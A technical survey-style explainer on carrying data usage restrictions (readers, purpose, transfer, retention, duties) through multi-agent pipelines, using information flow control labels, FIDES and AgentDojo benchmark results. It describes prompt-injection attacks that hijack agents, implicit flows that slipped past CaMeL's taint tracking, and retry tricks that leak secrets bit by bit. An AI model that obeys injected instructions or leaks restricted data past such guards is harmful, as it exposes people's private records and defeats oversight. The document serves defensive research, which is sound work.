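# Making usage restrictions travel with data through chains of AI agents

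## What usage restrictions are, and how agents pass data along

A usage restriction is a condition on who may see data, what they may use it for, where they may send it, how long they may keep it, or what they must do to it first. Hospitals, banks and employers routinely attach such conditions to records. Until recently, only people and programs that handled one kind of record had to honor them. AI agents now read and forward some of this data. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, such as search, email or a database, and read their results. Agents rewrite much of what they handle, so a restriction attached to a file may be missing from an agent's paraphrase of that file.

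Suppose an insurer receives a medical report supporting a claim. Only claims staff may read the report, and only to handle the claim. It may not leave the company without approval, and the company must delete it after 30 days. An agent reads the report, summarizes it, stores a note and hands part of the job to a second agent, which drafts an email to an outside clinic. By the time the draft exists, the agents have had several chances to lose each of these four restrictions, even though nobody has bad intentions and the email may be useful.

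### Access and use

Access control decides whether a party may open a file, and the check happens only when the request arrives. Usage control covers everything that happens to the data after that.

Pretschner, Hilty and Basin (2006), in *Distributed Usage Control*, drew the line by time. Conditions on the past and present, which they called provisions, belong to access control: software can check before release that the requester works in claims, or that the patient has signed a consent form. Conditions on the recipient's future behavior, which they called obligations, escape that check, because the behavior has not happened yet. Their examples could have come from the insurer: no storage beyond 30 days, no further distribution, no processing for any purpose but the agreed one. (Their "obligation" covers all of these. "Duty" here has a narrower sense, something the recipient must actively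 do.)

They also worked through a small chain in which a mobile phone sends its location to the network operator, which forwards it to a company that runs a location service. The operator receives data in one exchange and supplies it in the next. If the phone's owner wants the service company to delete the location after use, that demand reaches the company only if the operator passes it on with the data.

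A data supplier that controls the recipient's system can block breaches of its usage restrictions. Without that control, it may still be able to detect a breach and respond, much as police who cannot stop drivers from running a red light can photograph and fine them. For some restrictions, the supplier can do neither and must rely on the recipient's promise. Outsiders cannot easily verify that data have been deleted, though a trustworthy log can show that the delete command ran.

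Researchers at the Technical University of Munich pointed out that the same data can exist in several representations at once. *Distributed Data Usage Control* gives the example of a picture from the web, which exists as network packets, an object in the page, a grid of pixels and a file in the browser's cache. Someone who wants to protect the picture wants to protect all of these, so usage control has to follow the data from one representation to the next. Agents create more representations, and these no longer resemble each other. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) count seven states of information (collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon) and argue that classical data governance covers only the first.

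### Five kinds of restriction

The insurer's report has an example of each kind.

| Kind | What it limits or requires | The insurer's version | What a check has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Who may see the data | Claims staff only | Who will see the output |
| Purpose | What they may use it for | Handling this claim | Why the agent is acting |
| Onward transfer | Where they may send it | Not outside the company without approval | The destination, and who approved it |
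| Retention | How long they may keep it | 30 days | The age and location of every copy |
| Duties | What they must do with it | Delete it when the 30 days end | Evidence that the step took place |

The 30-day rule appears twice because it both limits storage and requires someone to act. Other duties, such as anonymizing a record before sharing it or notifying the patient of each use, have no time limit. Purpose is probably the hardest kind of restriction to check by machine, because the same sentence from the report can be used for the claim and later for a pricing model without any change to the text.

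It also matters who gives approval. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates sources that may contribute facts from sources that may change permissions. A document can supply content for a summary, but only a designated approver can authorize release. Even a bare "yes", which carries almost no information, can determine whether confidential data leave the organization.

Several of these kinds fit into a single test that software can run on each document an agent retrieves. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), agent g, working for user u in context c, may read document d only if all four of these hold:

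κ(d) ≤ C, u ∈ ACL(d), scope(d) ∩ Θ(g) ≠ ∅, purpose(c) ∈ P

Here κ(d) is the document's confidentiality class, and C is the highest class the policy allows. ACL(d) is the list of people who may open the document, Θ(g) is the area of business open to the agent, and P is the set of allowed purposes. If any document fails, the whole step is inadmissible. For notes that an agent wants to save, the policy also covers the note's owner, how long it may be kept and any cleaning it needs first. The test requires d to have a class, an access list and a scope, which a summary of d lacks until something assigns them.

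### How agents read, remember and hand over

Inside an agent, a model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls the software that runs this loop the harness. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of a tool call. The model sees descriptions of the available tools and writes a structured request, then the host software executes the request and returns the result to the model. Because the model never accesses the database or the mail server directly, ordinary software outside the model, called a guard, can allow or block an action before it takes effect.

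A model's context is everything it reads at a given step, including the user's request, earlier turns and tool results. With a plain chatbot, a filter on the final answer could protect private data reasonably well. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) explains that with agents, data no longer passes through a single checkpoint. Sensitive facts can leave through a database query, the arguments of a tool call, a saved note or a message to another agent, and a filter on the final answer does not check any of these.

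Many agents also keep notes in a memory that lasts beyond the conversation. Several agents or users may share this memory, so a note from one person's session can appear in another's. Storing notes also creates a duty to delete them, and Lahjouji and Colaco found no control in the literature that fulfills this duty yet.

Compaction affects an agent's memory within a single task. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the prompt grows with the conversation. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* points out that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and use up the window. Near the limit, the harness replaces older conversation with a shorter summary. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes an automatic version of this, which can happen without the user asking for it or noticing, and Docker sets the default trigger for its own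 agents at 90% of the window. After enough rounds, the agent works from a generic version of its own history. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this summarization drift and says that this kind of memory fails on edge cases. A usage restriction looks very much like an edge case, because it can be a single sentence on a cover page that is irrelevant to the work until someone wants to send something.

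Delegation means that one agent hands part of its task, with some data and authority, to another. Coding agents already do this when they start several workers in parallel. Delegation outside coding was still rare in mid-2026, judging by the companies Reid and colleagues consulted. The handover is often free text, and the receiving agent cannot tell what the sender included on purpose from what it should have removed. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping separate records of who passed authority to whom and of where information came from and may go. For example, the insurer's second agent can be authorized to send email and still hold text that should not be emailed.

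In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page or an attachment, to make the agent act for the attacker. This works because instructions and data reach the model as the same kind of text. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a problem of authority, in which untrusted content gains the user's permissions. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives designers the rule of thumb that a model's mistake or an injection can cause anything an agent can do at a user's request. A restriction that depends on the model behaving correctly can therefore fail in either case.

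### The medical report, step by step

Each step in the insurer's case keeps the information moving and gives some restriction an opportunity to fall off.

| Step | What survives | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the report through a tool | The full text | The access list, if the tool returns only the text and leaves the file's settings behind |
| It writes a summary | The diagnosis and treatment dates | All four conditions, if the summary covers only the medicine |
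| It stores a note in shared memory | The main findings | The limit to claims staff, and the 30-day clock, which may run only on the original file |
| The harness compacts the conversation | The state of the task | An earlier instruction that nothing leaves without approval |
| The agent delegates to a second agent | The facts needed for the email | The purpose, and any sign that the facts came from a restricted report |
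| The second agent drafts the email | Whatever it received | The last chance to ask for approval before the data leave |

Laundering happens when information survives in another form but loses its usage restriction. This can happen without an attacker. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. The agent may disclose the figures to Marco while trying to be helpful.

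Some omissions do no harm. If the second agent learns only that the claim file is complete, the restrictions on the medical data arguably no longer serve a purpose. But a person or program still has to make that judgment, and the agent that wrote the sentence is an awkward choice.

### Three places to keep a restriction

A restriction can be written into the text itself, as under the US rules on substance-use treatment records in eCFR's *Consent requirements*. When a treatment program discloses records with the patient's consent, it must include a written notice and either a copy of the consent or a clear explanation of its scope. The shortest permitted notice reads "42 CFR part 2 prohibits unauthorized use or disclosure of these records." Certain recipients that use contractors must give them the same notice and bind them by written contract. This system depends on the notice being read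 by people or organizations that a regulator can hold to account. A language model receives the notice as one more passage in its context, and may follow it, ignore it or leave it out of a summary. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which models summarizing multi-party meetings leaked private information roughly 40% of the time despite explicit privacy instructions.

Usage restrictions can also be stored in metadata, outside the text. The health-data standards body HL7 does this in FHIR, its standard for exchanging medical records. Under HL7's *Security Labels*, a field separate from a record's clinical content can hold codes for a permitted purpose, "delete after use" or "do not re-use". The recipient must enforce the codes and pass them on. HL7 acknowledges that this works best where all parties have agreed in advance to honor the codes, since an outside system may not recognize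 them. Because the codes can themselves be revealing, the standard keeps tags such as "no disclosure without consent" off the overall label of a bundle of records when they would expose something private. For agents, Microsoft has built prototypes that put similar tags in the metadata of tool calls and results, and the software around the model copies them from one step to the next.

The restriction can also stay with the data's owner, whom the software asks each time. Microsoft comes close to this with a policy for posting to a team channel. Before an agent posts something that untrusted content may have influenced, the software fetches the channel's current members and compares them with the people who may read the message. If the channel contains anyone else, a person decides whether to allow the post. Reid and colleagues describe a stricter design in which agents handle only placeholders,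 and a trusted layer checks permission before it fills in the real values. Asking each time catches changes made after a notice was written, such as a patient withdrawing consent. But the owner has to be reachable and able to identify the data in question. The insurer's records system identifies the report by its file number, so it has no entry for a paragraph that a model composed from the report.

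That problem comes from how language models produce text. A program that copies a file can copy its attributes along with its contents. A model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and generates new tokens one at a time, any of which may depend on anything in the sequence. The output doesn't record which inputs affected it. Searching for matching text won't reliably connect a summary to its source report, because the two may not share a single phrase. If the model writes "confidential" at the top, that is more generated text, which the next model can drop, so software outside the model has to attach the tag. The cautious way is to give the output a label that respects the restrictions on everything the model read, under a combining rule known as a join. This can restrict text that doesn't need it. If the context includes one medical report, even a sentence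 about the clinic's opening hours comes out restricted.

The insurer's draft email raises questions that did not arise when access to the original report was checked. Can labels carry over from the report to summaries and notes without restricting everything the agent writes, and who may loosen a label? If a label is lost, can anyone still trace a sentence to its source document? Can the insurer send the terms of use to the clinic with the data, and would anything there enforce them? Is "claims staff only" the right rule when the patient's own doctor asks? When researchers test real agents with summarization, delegation and prompt injection, how often do the restrictions survive, and which forms of enforcement work in practice?

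## Information flow control: labels that follow data through a computation

An information flow control system labels every piece of data, derives a label for everything computed from it, and checks that label before anything leaves the system. The theory dates from the 1970s, when a common worry was that a program on a military computer would copy top secret data into an unclassified file. File permissions did not prevent this if the program could open both files. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) set out the mathematics that later systems use, and distinguished the right to access information from the right to pass it on.

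### The lattice

A ⊑ B means that data labeled A may flow to a place labeled B. A ⊔ B is the join, the label for anything computed from data labeled A and data labeled B. (Denning used other symbols.) Denning argued that the rules for these two operations follow from what would go wrong without them:

- Data may stay where it is, so A ⊑ A.
- If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C, then A ⊑ C. Otherwise a program could evade a ban on direct copying by copying in two steps.
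- If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ A, the two labels do the same job and the system can drop one.
- A ⊑ A ⊔ B, and likewise for B. Otherwise a program that may not copy a number could add zero to it and copy the sum.
- If A and B may each flow to C, then A ⊔ B may too, so the join is no stricter than it has to be.

A finite set of labels is a lattice if it satisfies these rules and has a lowest label, for data that may go anywhere. It also has a highest label, and data with that label may not flow to any other label.

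The smallest useful lattice has two labels, public and secret. Military classifications have four ranked levels, and the join of two levels is the higher one. Not all labels can be ranked this way. Denning described a system holding medical, financial and criminal records, in which each label is a set of these properties and neither "medical" nor "financial" ranks above the other. Data that mixes the two may go only to places whose label includes both.

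### Merging reader sets

A label can also be a list of the people who may read the data. A shorter list is stricter, so the join keeps only the people who appear on every list.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy at the insurer may read a medical report, and Ben, Cy and Dee may read a note about the customer's premiums. An agent summarizes both:

{Ana, Ben, Cy} ⊔ {Ben, Cy, Dee} = {Ana, Ben, Cy} ∩ {Ben, Cy, Dee} = {Ben, Cy}

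The summary's label excludes Ana because she may not read the note, and Dee because she may not read the report. The label {Ben} would also satisfy both sources' restrictions, but it would needlessly exclude Cy. If the agent then adds two more documents to the summary, the list of permitted readers may shrink further.

| The agent adds | Who may read that document | Who may read the result |
|---|---|---|
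| Medical report | Ana, Ben, Cy | Ana, Ben, Cy |
| Premium note | Ben, Cy, Dee | Ben, Cy |
| Fraud check | Cy, Dee | Cy |
| Staffing memo | Ana, Dee | Nobody |

The merged result has no permitted readers, even though every source document had at least two. The order of merging doesn't matter. Intersecting the reader lists can only remove names, so no later input restores a reader, even a press release that anyone may read. Cutting the staffing memo's sentences from the text doesn't help either, because the label reflects what went into the computation and the software cannot detect how much of the memo remains.

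Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, called this steady tightening label creep and judged that it made run-time labels too restrictive to be generally useful. Denning pointed out that tightening can also leak information, because when a file's label rises and the file disappears from a user's view, the user learns something from its disappearance.

Agents are especially prone to label creep, because each tool result joins the context that the model reads at the next step. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses LIO, an existing Haskell library, to control agents. LIO keeps one "current label" for the running program and raises it with every read. It can also run a subtask separately and return the result in a sealed container with its own label. The main agent can pass the container to an email tool without opening it,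 so the main agent's label doesn't rise. This works only while the main agent can do its job without opening the container.

### Trust labels

The same mathematics can track trust. Sabelfeld and Myers credit Biba, a security researcher of the 1970s, with observing that integrity mirrors confidentiality. While confidentiality labels keep data from reaching the wrong destinations, integrity labels keep data from the wrong sources out of places that need to rely on it.

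If a label lists the people who may have written something, a longer list means less trust, so the join is the union of the lists. A payment instruction that draws on Ana's notes and an outsider's email lists both as possible authors, so software that accepts payment instructions only from staff will refuse it. If the only levels are trusted and untrusted, anything that mixes the two is untrusted. Systems often pair secrecy labels with trust labels, which puts trusted public data at the bottom of the lattice and untrusted secret data at the top.

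Trust labels also creep, and Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on task completion. They simulated a worst case in which any subagent that read an injected instruction obeyed it. With label checks on, an agent running the model Opus 4.7 resisted all 735 attacks and completed 351 of its 735 assigned tasks. With the checks off, it resisted 425 attacks and completed 523 tasks. Blocking every attack therefore reduced the number of completed tasks by about a third.

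Integrity only partly mirrors confidentiality. Sabelfeld and Myers observe that a program can damage integrity without any outside influence, simply by computing something wrongly. If an agent misreads a dose in a trusted report, its summary will be wrong but still carry the trusted label.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined what complete protection would mean. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Let w be any sequence of commands that users give the system, and let P_G(w) be the same sequence with group G's commands deleted. Write ⟦w⟧ᵤ for what user u sees after w. Then G does not interfere with group G′ if, for every w and every u in G′,

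⟦w⟧ᵤ = ⟦P_G(w)⟧ᵤ

Researchers usually test programs for leaks by comparing two runs that differ only in their secret input. If the insurer's report changes from a broken wrist to cancer and everything else stays the same, an email to someone who isn't allowed to know the diagnosis must be identical in both runs. A language model picks its words partly at random, so for an agent, each possible email must have the same probability in both runs.

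*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a theorem of this kind for every program in a small language for building agents, including agents that write and run their own code. The proof assistant Lean checked the proof. The theorem does not cover what an observer could learn from a program that never finishes, a common exception in this field. Goguen and Meseguer made a larger exception, for secrets that people infer by combining answers they are allowed to see.

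### Copying a secret and acting on it

In an explicit flow, the content itself moves, as when an agent pastes the diagnosis into an email. In an implicit flow, the agent's choice of action reveals the content. Suppose the agent emails a cancer clinic only when the diagnosis is cancer. Even if the email contains only an appointment request, the clinic learns the diagnosis. If the clinic knows the rule, it also learns something when no email comes.

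Taint tracking passes labels along while the system runs. It catches explicit flows well and can catch some implicit ones. Fenton, whose work Denning built on, proposed labeling the program's current position, so that anything written inside a branch that depends on a secret also becomes secret. But labels change only when the program executes a step, so taint tracking can miss an implicit flow that runs through a step the program skips.

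In Fenton's own counterexample, a is a secret that is either true or false, and b and c start out false and public. If a is false, the program sets c to true. Then, if c is false, it sets b to true.

| Secret a | First instruction | Second instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Skipped, so c stays false and public | Runs, and sets b to true | b is true and public |
| False | Runs, and makes c true and secret | Skipped, so b stays false | b is false and public |

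In both cases b ends up as an exact copy of a, with a public label. Garby and colleagues found the same gap in CaMeL, a recent defense against prompt injection that tracks labels through code written by a model. CaMeL blocked a program that sent an email directly when a secret bank balance was above some threshold, but allowed a version that passed the answer through a variable on the branch not taken. They also found a leak in the ordinary code around CaMeL, which retried blocked programs without tracking anything. Whether an attempt is blocked can reveal one bit of the secret, so an attacker who can keep retrying can extract all of it.

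The classic remedy is to analyze the program before it runs, since a compiler can examine both branches. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* describes a compiler check that can prove that public results do not depend on secret input. But a language model's choices are computed from numerical weights, so a compiler has no branches to inspect. To be safe, software would have to treat everything the agent does after reading a secret, including taking no action, as secret.

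In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues considered this too strict because it would essentially stop an agent from using any publicly visible tool once it had read something confidential. Their system, FIDES, aims for a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which restricts direct flows of data but allows an observer to learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order.

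*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compared FIDES with the paper's own tracker, NeuroTaint. In 40 scenarios with implicit flows, FIDES caught 17 and NeuroTaint caught 37. In 140 control scenarios where the data did not propagate, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised one. Because the paper was testing its own tracker, the exact gap deserves some caution. But the theory predicts both the false alarms, because labels on a whole context cover too much, and the missed flows, because labels on actions don't capture what an agent reveals by not acting.

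### Who may loosen a label

If labels could only tighten, an agent that read the medical report could send the patient's doctor a summary only if the doctor was already on the reader list. Declassification is an authorized step that loosens a confidentiality label, for example by adding a reader. Endorsement, its counterpart for integrity, raises the trust label of untrusted data. A claims officer might phone a clinic to confirm the bank details in its email, then endorse them so the agent can use them for a payment.

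In older systems, a central authority decided when to declassify. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, gave that power to the owners of the data. Their labels list each owner along with the readers that owner allows. Suppose the hospital owns the report and the insurer owns the premium note. The summary's label is then

{hospital: Ana, Ben, Cy; insurer: Ben, Cy, Dee}

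Only Ben and Cy appear on both lists, so only they may read the summary, as before. But the label now also shows which owner excludes Ana and which excludes Dee. The insurer can give Ana access by adding her to its own list, but giving Dee access requires the hospital's consent. A plain reader set of {Ben, Cy} omits this information, so anyone who wanted to add a reader would have to trace the summary back to its sources to find out whom to ask.

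Programs use these powers on an owner's behalf. Code can declassify an owner's data only if the owner has authorized it to act for them, and it can process data that its user may not read, since the label still controls where the results go. Myers and Liskov illustrate this with a medical study:

1. A patient's record starts out readable by the patient and the hospital. A trusted program, acting for the patient, removes names and other identifying details and hands ownership of the shortened record to the researchers.
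2. The researchers add the supplier of a statistics package to their list of readers, so that the package can analyze the data. The supplier can read the data but cannot pass it on, because it isn't an owner.
3. The package combines the records with its supplier's private database. The result carries both owners' restrictions, and at first only the supplier may read it.
4. The supplier removes its own restriction from the result, without having to declassify its whole database.
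5. The researchers remove theirs and publish. This is safe only if the study has so many patients that nobody can work back to any one of them.

Each release depends on someone's judgment about what the output reveals. Myers and Liskov's password checker, for example, has to declassify its yes-or-no answer. Someone who kept guessing could eventually use those answers to find a password, so the programmer has to decide that one answer reveals little enough to release.

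When an agent decides to release data, it matters what influenced that decision, because a label offers little protection if an injected instruction can persuade the agent to declassify a report. One of the rules that Costa and colleagues describe therefore allows consequential tool calls only when untrusted data has not influenced them. In Garby and colleagues' language, endorsement is an instruction that a reviewer can find in the program, and their theorem guarantees that endorsing data does not weaken its confidentiality protection.

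In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands classify the research on such releases by what information a system releases, who releases it, where in the system the release occurs, and when. Ownership determines who may release data, but leaves the other three questions to whoever writes the releasing code.

### Labels between machines

On one computer, a single operating system can check every label, but the insurer and an outside clinic have no shared system that can do this. *Securing Distributed Systems with Information Flow Control* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and Mazières, 2008) presents DStar, which carries labels across a network without requiring a machine that everyone trusts.

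The DStar paper's running example is PayMaxx, a payroll site where a flaw had let an unsophisticated attacker download 100,000 users' tax forms. Under DStar, the database would mark each user's data with a separate secrecy category. The untrusted program that fills in the forms could process a user's data but send it only to the web server handling that user's session, so even a malicious program could not send one user's data to another. Once the user had logged in, the database, which owns the category, would share ownership with that server, giving it the right to release the finished form to the user's browser.

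Each machine runs a program called an exporter, and only exporters send and receive DStar messages over the network. Leaving aside the extra rights of owners, a message may pass from sender S to receiver R only if

L_S ⊑ L_M ⊑ L_R

where L_M is the message's label. The sender's machine checks the left half and the receiver's machine checks the right half. This works only if the sender has reason to trust the receiving exporter, and DStar leaves that decision to the owners of the categories in the label. An owner can have a signed certificate issued that names the exporters it trusts. Each category's name includes the public key of the exporter that created it, so another machine can verify the certificates without a central authority. It can also do so without contacting anyone, which matters because a request for credentials can itself reveal that a secret message is on its way.

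DStar limits the damage from a compromised machine but cannot make that machine obey the labels. In the web server that Zeldovich and colleagues built, a compromised machine could expose the data of users who were using it or had recently used it. Ordinary Linux does not track labels, so DStar relies on all the software on a Linux machine to obey them. The insurer would face the same problem with a clinic that runs no label-tracking software. The insurer could refuse to send the data, or declassify it and rely on a contract.

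### Purpose, expiry and "anonymize first"

Reader sets cover only one of the five kinds of usage restriction. The label {Ben, Cy} doesn't specify whether Ben may use the summary for pricing, when to delete it, or whether to remove the patient's name before sending it to anyone else. Richer labels can express some of these restrictions.

| Restriction | A label that could carry it | How two labels combine | What else it needs |
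|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Set of permitted purposes | Keep the purposes on both lists | A reliable statement of why the agent is acting |
| Expiry | Last permitted date | Keep the earlier date | A clock, and something that deletes the copies |
| "Anonymize first" | A tag for identifiable data | Keep the tag if either source has it | A trusted program that anonymizes and removes the tag |
| "Only with approval" | A tag for data that needs approval | Keep the tag if either source has it | A record of who approved what |

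The lattice can represent permitted purposes the same way it represents permitted readers. If the insurer may use the report for claims and fraud checks, and the premium note for claims and pricing, it may use a summary of both only for claims. But although an email tool can look up a recipient, it has no similar way to look up a purpose. If the model supplies the purpose, an injected instruction can make it supply a false one.

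The tag for identifiable data works like Denning's medical and financial properties, and the program that removes it has the same role as the trusted program in the medical study. The lattice can guarantee that nothing else removes the tag, but not that the program found every name. Approval depends on past events, and Costa and colleagues note that a guard can check an agent's past actions along with its labels. The guard could then allow an email only after the designated approver had agreed to that particular message.

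Expiry is harder to enforce with flow control than other restrictions. If an agent summarizes a report that expires in June and a note that expires in December, the summary should expire in June, and a guard can refuse to open or send it after that. But flow control acts only when data moves, and the expired summary may still be stored in the agent's memory. DStar's certificates also expire, but they certify trust in a machine, so their expiry can stop new messages without removing data that has already arrived. Deletion is a duty, so another program has to find the copies and delete them.

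## Applying labels to a single tool-using agent

A language model's output doesn't show which inputs shaped it, so the harness has to apply labels from outside the model. The main design choice is how much the model can read. A model that reads everything can plan freely, but its output inherits every restriction on the data in its context. Keeping sensitive data out of the context leaves the output unrestricted, but the model may then lack the information it needs to choose its next step.

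### The simplest labeled planner

A planner is the part of the harness that prompts the model for the next step and carries out that step. Costa and colleagues start with a basic planner that keeps the whole conversation under a single label, which is the join of the labels on all the messages so far. The planner also applies this label to the model's next output and to any tool call the model requests.

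Suppose Ana, a claims officer at the insurer, asks an agent to summarize a new medical report for Ben and to put a reminder in her own calendar. Her request is trusted and contains no secrets. The report came from an outside hospital, so it is labeled untrusted, and only Ana, Ben and Cy may read it. Once the agent opens the report, its whole context becomes untrusted and readable only by those three. If the policy requires a trusted context for sending messages and changing calendars, the agent can no longer send Ben the summary or add Ana's reminder, even though the reminder has nothing to do with the report. This problem is called label creep, and a single untrusted email can cause it.

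Some systems loosen this rule by estimating which inputs influenced an output. FIDES keeps the cautious rule and instead limits what enters the context. Microsoft (2026) now ships FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework.

### Hiding data in variables

In FIDES, each field of a tool result can have its own label. The planner leaves a field visible if adding it to the current context would not tighten the context's label. It stores the other fields in variables and shows the model only the variable names. The model can pass these names to other tools without seeing the contents.

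Ana's request for a summary then runs as follows:

1. The request enters the context, which starts out trusted and public.
2. The agent opens the report. The tool returns a file number, which is trusted and public, and the report's text, which is neither. FIDES puts the text in a variable, so the context keeps its label.
3. The model asks a second model to summarize the variable. This second model has no tools and does not share the main model's context. FIDES stores its answer in a new variable, whose label is the join of the context's label and the report's.
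4. The model requests a message to Ben and gives the second variable's name as the text. FIDES fills in the summary, along with its label.
5. Before the message leaves, a guard checks the labels. The decision to write to Ben came from a trusted context, and Ben is one of the summary's permitted readers, so the message goes out.

If the report contains a hidden instruction to email the file to a stranger, only the second model reads it. That model cannot send anything, but it may obey the instruction in some other way, such as by writing an empty summary. To rule this out, an insurer could require the message text to be trusted as well, but then the agent could never send a summary of an outside document.

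In the last step, the guard decides by combining two rules. One requires that the decision to send the data, and the choice of recipient, came from a trusted context. The other requires that everyone who will receive the data is on its reader list. How an organization combines these rules matters a great deal for usage restrictions, as two cases show. In the first case, Ana herself asks the agent to send the summary to an outside clinic that is not on the list. In the second, injected text in the context makes the agent send the summary to Ben, who is on the list.

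| Policy for the sending tool | Ana's request to send to the clinic | Injected message to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted decision | Allowed | Blocked |
| Permitted readers | Blocked | Allowed |
| Both rules | Blocked | Blocked |
| Either rule | Allowed | Allowed |

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) chose "either rule" for tools that send data out because they reasoned that a release decided in a trusted context is intentional. This suits a personal assistant whose user owns the data. But the insurer's report cannot leave the company without approval, which Ana may not be authorized to give. To enforce that restriction, the insurer would need to apply the reader rule even when the request is genuine.

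### Plans that depend on the data

Hiding data works well when the agent can plan without seeing it. Costa and colleagues call such a task data independent. Let D be the set of possible contents of the agent's data sources, and let ⟦t⟧d be the set of action sequences that complete task t when the contents are d. The task is data independent if

⋂_{d ∈ D} ⟦t⟧d ≠ ∅

which means that at least one sequence works whatever the data turn out to be. (Queries to the model don't count as actions here.) For the insurer, the range looks like this:

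| Ana's request | What the main model must learn | How FIDES can handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the report to Ben | Nothing | Passes a variable to the message tool |
| Summarize the report for Ben | Nothing | Has the second model write the summary |
| Book a second opinion if the report recommends one | Yes or no | Gets a one-word answer from the second model |
| Do whatever the report asks | The text itself | Opens the variable, which makes the context untrusted |

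For the third request, FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to a fixed format. The inference software blocks any word that does not fit, so the answer can only be "yes" or "no". FIDES then adds the format to the label. It ranks formats by how much information they can carry, with yes-or-no answers lowest, then choices from a short list, then free text. A policy can therefore allow an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would block an untrusted paragraph. An attacker who controls the report can still cause an unnecessary appointment, but cannot use a yes-or-no answer to pass on a new instruction.

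The same shortcut is riskier for confidentiality. FIDES's narrowest format, a single bit, is too small for most attacks, but it may be enough to reveal an entire secret, such as whether a patient has cancer.

### What FIDES guarantees

FIDES enforces explicit secrecy together with safety. For explicit secrecy, take one run of the agent and let g be the combined effect of its tool calls on stored data. Write d₁ =_L d₂ if two versions of the stored data agree on everything public. Explicit secrecy requires that

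if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

If the agent had made the same calls with a different secret in storage, the public results would have been the same. This property is weaker than noninterference, because the secret may still affect which calls the agent makes.

Safety means that calls violating the policy never run. The guard enforces this even if an injection has completely taken over the model.

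Both guarantees assume that the user's request, the system instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. Every tool must label its results correctly, and someone must write a suitable policy for each tool. Labels can be wrong from the start. In their tests, Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its only permitted readers, although someone might have shared it more widely. Their analysis leaves out timing and message sizes, which can also leak information.

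Kolluri and colleagues also count the planning model as trusted. If a confused model requests a call that breaks the policy, the guard will refuse it. But if the model sends Ben the summary of the wrong claim, the guard will let the message through as long as Ben is allowed to read both.

### The AgentDojo results

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, simulates an office workspace, a travel agency, a bank and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. Costa and colleagues paired each task with every attacker goal in the same setting, used an attack that assumes the attacker knows which tools the agent has, and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

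| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic planner with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Share of tasks whose plan depends on the data | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner, averaged over the four settings. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, the gain was 16 points. With GPT-4o, however, FIDES did not outperform the basic planner on travel tasks. Many travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaks, so the checks did not lower the basic planner's score there, while GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables. Switching from GPT-4o to o1 raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%.

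Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES, because nothing stopped the model from opening a variable and following instructions it found there. With checks, the researchers counted no successful attacks against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three against FIDES, but the researchers dismissed them after inspection. Across all planners, the dismissed cases included calls that the guard had blocked, messages that the policy allowed, and injections that changed the wording of an answer without changing any tool call. An attack that only corrupted the summary of a medical report would therefore not count as a success.

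Other choices in the experiment also made a clean result more likely. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A company labeling its own data would not have a list of those places. The researchers also hid data only when it was untrusted, never because it was confidential, and they left out the fixed answer formats because few tasks needed them. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about injections, but much less about whether a reader list stays attached to data as an agent works with it.

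One banking task shows how an agent can satisfy the checks without doing the job properly. The user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the untrusted transaction descriptions and left the amounts and dates visible. The model judged a large payment suspicious from its amount alone and changed the password. The guard allowed the change because the context was still trusted.

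These results are from 2025, with models that are now old. *Trident* (2026), which presents a competing design, reran FIDES on AgentDojo and found that FIDES completed 25.8% of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 38.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with an average of about 50% in the original test. The rerun used Microsoft's released software and a single type of policy, which may account for some of the gap.

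### CaMeL and the dual-model pattern

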